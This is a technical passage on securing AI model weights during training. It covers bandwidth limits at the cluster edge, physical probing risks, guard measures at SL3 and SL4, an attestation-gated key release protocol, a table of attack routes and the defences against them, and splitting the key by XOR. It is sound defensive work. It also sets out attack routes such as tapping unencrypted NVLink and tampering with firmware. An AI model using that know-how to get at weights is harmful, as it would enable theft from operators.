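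A limit on outbound bandwidth cannot apply to a single training server, because training needs fast links between servers. The eight main network adapters of a DGX H100 carry 400 gigabits per second each, enough to send the full contents of its GPU memory to other servers in less than two seconds. The limit has to apply at the edge of the cluster, where a training job needs much less bandwidth.

Thiergart and colleagues make this limit physical and confine each protected cluster to one building. Encrypted drives would carry larger transfers. They acknowledge that this design may make training across several sites infeasible.

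### Physical probing

A thief with access to the machine room could tap the NVLink connections, which carry unencrypted data on Hopper, or the host's memory bus. Eavesdropping doesn't change firmware or settings, so a later attestation report would look normal. The thief could also tamper with the flash bus so that a component receives different firmware from what its ERoT checked.

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt these links, which gives an attacker fewer chances to steal the weights. But the TEE.fail attack got past a CPU's memory encryption, and the GPU still has to decrypt the weights to compute with them.

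Operators therefore depend on locks, guards and inspections. At SL3, RAND recommends frequent sweeps for intruders (for example, hourly) and routine searches for unauthorised devices (for example, monthly). At SL4, it calls for guards and digital systems on every access route, so that even two people together cannot reach the machines without further approval. Thiergart and colleagues add shielded racks to these measures, because electronics give off radio signals that can reveal the data inside.

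### A decryption key that depends on attestation

An operator can combine several of these checks by encrypting the stored weights with a key D, keeping D in a separate key service, and giving it only to a node that passes attestation. Suppose the node runs the training job in a confidential virtual machine with all eight GPUs.

1. The virtual machine creates a new key pair in its protected memory and asks the service for D.
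2. The service sends a nonce.
3. The CPU, the eight GPUs and the four NVSwitches sign reports. The CPU's report includes a hash of the nonce, the virtual machine's new public key and the keys of the attached devices.
4. The service checks the signatures, the devices' identities, their measurements and their settings.
5. If everything passes, the service encrypts D with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
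6. The virtual machine decrypts D, loads the weights and sends them to the GPUs over encrypted connections.

If V stands for the checks on all thirteen signatures and the nonce, K_i and m_i are the key and measurements of device i, Reg is the operator's register of devices and A is its list of approved measurements and settings, the service releases D only when

V = true, and K_i is in Reg and m_i is in A for every device i.

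Encrypting D with the new public key protects it when the reply passes through the host, which the operator may not trust. The register stops a thief from substituting reports from another machine or from a processor whose attestation key has leaked.

An Anthropic white paper on confidential inference distinguishes accelerators that natively support a protected environment from designs that bridge a CPU's protected environment to the accelerator. With native support, the service can require the accelerator's own report before release. In a bridged design, it may have only the CPU's report, which does not show what the accelerator is running.

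| Route | Does the key release block it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted firmware | Yes, on devices that report | Devices that don't report should see only encrypted data, but could interrupt the job |
| Old signed firmware | Yes, if the release is off the approved list | Releases whose flaws nobody has announced |
| Compromised management controller | Mostly | The controller can restart the node or block the request |
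| Stolen firmware signing key | Yes, because the new hash is not on the list | Theft of the device certificate keys too, if the operator has no register |
| Compelled vendor | Only until the operator approves the release | An official release with a hidden flaw |
| Corruption after a clean boot | No | The virtual machine already has D |
| Copying by a host administrator | Yes, while confidential mode holds | Flaws in the CPU's or GPU's protection |
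| Copying by the training job | No | The job needs the weights |
| Physical probing | Partly: stolen drives are useless | Unencrypted links on Hopper, memory inside the GPU |

The key service also becomes a new target, since anyone who controls it can release D to a machine of their choice. Thiergart and colleagues ask that sensitive operations on the weights require two authorised people, with the rule enforced by cryptography where possible. The simplest way to do this is to split the key. The operator generates a random string D_a of the same length as D and computes D_b = D ⊕ D_a, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Two separate services each hold one part. Neither part alone reveals anything about D, so a thief has to compromise both services.

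The service also cannot take back a key, so if an intruder takes over the virtual machine after the node passes attestation, refusing further requests does not remove the weights from the GPUs. The operator can limit the damage by encrypting each saved copy of the model with a new key. If the node fails its next attestation, it gets no more keys and cannot read later copies, so a thief with no other access has only an unfinished model.
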